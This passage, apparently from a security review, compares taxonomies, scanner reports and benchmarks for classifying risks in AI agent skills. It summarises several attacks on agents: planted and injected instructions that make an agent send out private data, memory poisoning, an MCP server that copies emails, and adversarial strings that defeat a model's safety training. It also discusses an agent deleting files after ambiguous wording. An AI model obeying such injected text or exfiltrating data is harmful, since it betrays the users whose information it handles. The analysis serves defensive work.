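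Some reports differ only because one contains more findings. For a skill called *Agent Browser*, Cisco and Caterpillar both reported risky package installation, and Cisco also found that the skill's commands didn't match its declared permissions. A platform that combines scanner reports should merge duplicate findings, keep additional ones, and send conflicting verdicts to a person. To do that, it needs each finding's category and the original evidence, such as the line of text the finding is based on.

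Conversely, one category can cover several acts. Cisco reported Data Exfiltration several times in a skill called *botroast*. One finding was for sending data every 24 hours, another for extending the collection to anything in the workspace, and a third for submitting personal files to an outside service. Gao and colleagues recorded the same target for all three but different mechanisms: trigger abuse, privilege abuse and code execution. Distinguishing the mechanisms is useful because, for instance, turning off the schedule wouldn't stop the skill from submitting files when somebody ran it by hand.

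By their count, 85.5% of the 317 malicious skills had at least two mechanisms and 53.3% had at least two targets. The skills had 158 different combinations of values, and the most common one occurred in only 21 skills. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) assigns each risky skill to exactly one of seven categories, based on its main type of attack. This makes the totals easy to read, but a single category would leave out most of the description of *botroast*.

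These profiles of malicious skills are less reliable than the similarity scores. To fill in undetermined facets, the researchers had a language model, gpt-6-luna, propose values and support them with quotations from the reports and skills. Programs checked the quotations, but people haven't finished reviewing the results. The similarity scores don't depend on this step.

It seems odd that defense evasion was the most common target, at 70.7%, ahead of information theft at 37.9%, and that financial theft didn't appear at all. Attackers normally evade defenses to do something else. The scanners received only the SKILL.md files, which may contain little evidence of what a downloaded program would do.

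Two authors coded the material for the taxonomy separately, and a third person settled disagreements. The paper doesn't report how often the two agreed.

### Why scanners disagree

Scanners also disagree on the simpler question of which skills to flag. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them. Of these flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and 468 were flagged by all three. The Jaccard similarity between any two scanners' sets of flagged skills was at most 0.104.

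Much of the low overlap arises because the scanners inspect different things. VirusTotal mainly checks bundled files against known malware, while SkillSpector considers a skill's instructions and the access it declares. Among the 206 skills that the marketplace's review had judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector 6.8%. Among the skills the review had judged suspicious, VirusTotal flagged 12.7% and SkillSpector 75.3%.

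That comparison can't show which scanner was right, because the marketplace's verdicts came from an automated review by a language model. For *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), two people labelled 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. They flagged any skill that warranted human review, not only malicious ones. A scanner based on a language model found 61% of the skills they would flag, VirusTotal 25% and static analysis 22%. They would also have flagged about 24% of the skills that all three scanners had passed. The sample came from a pool of only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so these rates may not apply to the whole marketplace, but they are a good reason not to treat three clean reports as proof of safety.

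Missing context is another cause of disagreement. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that five scanners agreed on only 33 of the 8,402 skills that at least one of them had flagged. The researchers then used a language model to compare 2,887 flagged skills from a larger collection with the software projects they belonged to, and only 15 still looked suspicious. The others weren't necessarily harmless, since an attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill. But many alarms probably came from judging a skill without knowing its purpose, and better category names wouldn't fix that.

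### Does the same label call for the same defence?

Even if everyone used the same label, it might not lead to the right fix. Chu (2026) argues in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a label such as "prompt injection" groups attacks that need different defences. Chu instead classifies attacks by where they occur, in seven layers: the model, its reasoning, its memory, its tools, its communication with other agents, the ecosystem of outside components, and governance. Two parts of a system belong to different layers only if they have separate trust boundaries and need different defences.

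A second scale records how long an attack takes to cause harm. The harm may come immediately, later in the same session, in a future session, or after a delay unrelated to sessions. The scale is useful for attacks such as planting a false rule in an agent's memory, because checking only the current conversation would miss the link between the rule and the harm.

Chu tested the argument about labels on five attacks, using OWASP's 2023 list:

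| Attack | OWASP label | Layer | Defence Chu recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Postmark MCP server that secretly copies emails | Insecure Plugin Design | Ecosystem | Check the component's fingerprint before loading it |
| Code execution in GitHub Copilot through project files | Insecure Plugin Design | Tools | Sandbox tool output and mark it as untrusted |
| Harmful documents in an agent's stored knowledge | Training Data Poisoning | Memory | Record where each stored item came from |
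| A harmful prompt that agents pass to one another | Prompt Injection | Communication | Make agents authenticate each other, and use different models |
| A computer-generated string that defeats a model's safety training | Prompt Injection | Model | Train the model against such strings |

This is weak evidence. Chu's caption labels the last three attacks Prompt Injection, but the table labels the third Training Data Poisoning, which leaves only two pairs with a common label. Some of the labels are Chu's own interpretation, and the 2023 list was already out of date.

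The comparison also understates OWASP's advice. Chu describes the advice for the two plugin attacks as auditing or signing packages and checking schemas, but OWASP's entry mainly recommended strict, typed input and manual confirmation for sensitive plugins. Chu didn't try any of the defences against the five attacks, so the attacks illustrate the argument more than they test it.

Chu also offers a theorem that a defence reading only one layer can't detect an attack whose harmful content appears only in another. This is true, but it follows almost directly from the assumptions. Real attacks often cross layers, as Chu acknowledges. In case A, for example, a check on the agent's final tool request can stop the theft without reading the skill.

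The basic argument is still right, but the GitLab and Amazon flaws are better evidence for it, because both are recorded under CWE-1427 yet needed different repairs.

### A ranked list or several facets?

A ranked list is easier to use than facets. A manager can read ten entries in a few minutes and see which risks to address first, and a developer can look up the advice under each. Facets require several decisions for every incident and don't rank anything.

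People can apply facets consistently, at least to clear cases. *EvoRiskBench* (Kuang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses two facets, with nine entry points (partly based on Chu's layers) and five technical effects. Twenty people with relevant experience classified short scenarios without seeing the intended answers. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.904 for entry points and 0.723 for effects.

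This result is encouraging, but the study used only 11 scenarios, six for entry points and five for effects. The researchers chose them to represent the categories, and real skills are less clear-cut. The participants didn't classify anything with OWASP's lists, so the study can't show that facets are more consistent than a list.

Facets have a clear advantage for counting. When an injected email causes a leak, analysts record the source and the target separately, so they don't have to choose between the attack and its result, as they do with OWASP's lists. But the percentages within a facet can add up to more than 100%, because one incident can have several values.

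Combining facets can also reveal problems that don't show up in an overall figure. In tests by Kuang and colleagues, 4.44% of attacks on agents running Claude Opus 5 succeeded. But when harmful text arrived over the network and was meant to make the agent delete or corrupt something important, 17 of 30 attempts succeeded.

Clear rules can also make a familiar list more suitable for counting by removing much of the guesswork. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a catalogue that applies OWASP's list for agents to recorded failures. Each record can have several codes, with the dominant one first. The catalogue specifies what evidence each code requires and records the reason for every choice. It marks 36 records as out of scope instead of forcing them into an entry.

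Putting methods and goals on one list doesn't have the same benefit. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a taxonomy that separates attack methods from goals, but its main categories for user requests include one method, prompt injection, alongside four kinds of goal. A request that uses injection to steal a system prompt still fits two categories.

A list is practical for repair because each entry comes with advice. Facets can make the search for a remedy more precise: the source shows which supplier or channel to distrust, the mechanism shows what to block, and the target shows what to protect. But Gao and colleagues treat the underlying weakness as extra information outside their three facets, so an analyst who wants to know which check is missing still needs a CWE entry or something like ClawAudit's categories.

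A security team can use OWASP's lists for training and setting priorities, and record its incidents by facets, with a separate field for the missing safeguard. That way, the old records will remain usable if OWASP changes its numbering again.

### The invoice cases by facet

| Case | Source | Mechanism | Target | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: planted instruction | Supply chain | Instruction manipulation | Information theft | A block on unknown outside addresses |
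| B: injected instruction | External untrusted content | Instruction manipulation | Information theft | User approval for outgoing mail |
| C: ambiguous instruction | No value fits | No value fits | System damage | User confirmation before deletion |

Gao and colleagues' taxonomy doesn't include the last column. Without that column, cases A and B differ only in their source, which is fair because both attacks use a sentence to make the agent send out private data. The source matters because checking the skill before installation can help only in case A.

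Case B is harder to classify by the entry points that Kuang and colleagues use. The invoice arrives by email, and the agent may read it through an MCP mail server or as a saved file, which are different entry points for the same attack by the supplier. Gao and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining source according to whose influence enters the system, regardless of which file or tool carries it.

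Case C has a target, because the definition of a target covers any harm an event causes, intended or not. No source fits, however, because a source is where *malicious* influence enters, and there was none. Marking the source "undetermined" would be misleading, because the line about old files clearly came from the skill's honest author. Adding a source called "legitimate instruction" and a mechanism called "ambiguous wording" would fill the gap and let an organisation count accidental deletions alongside deliberate ones.
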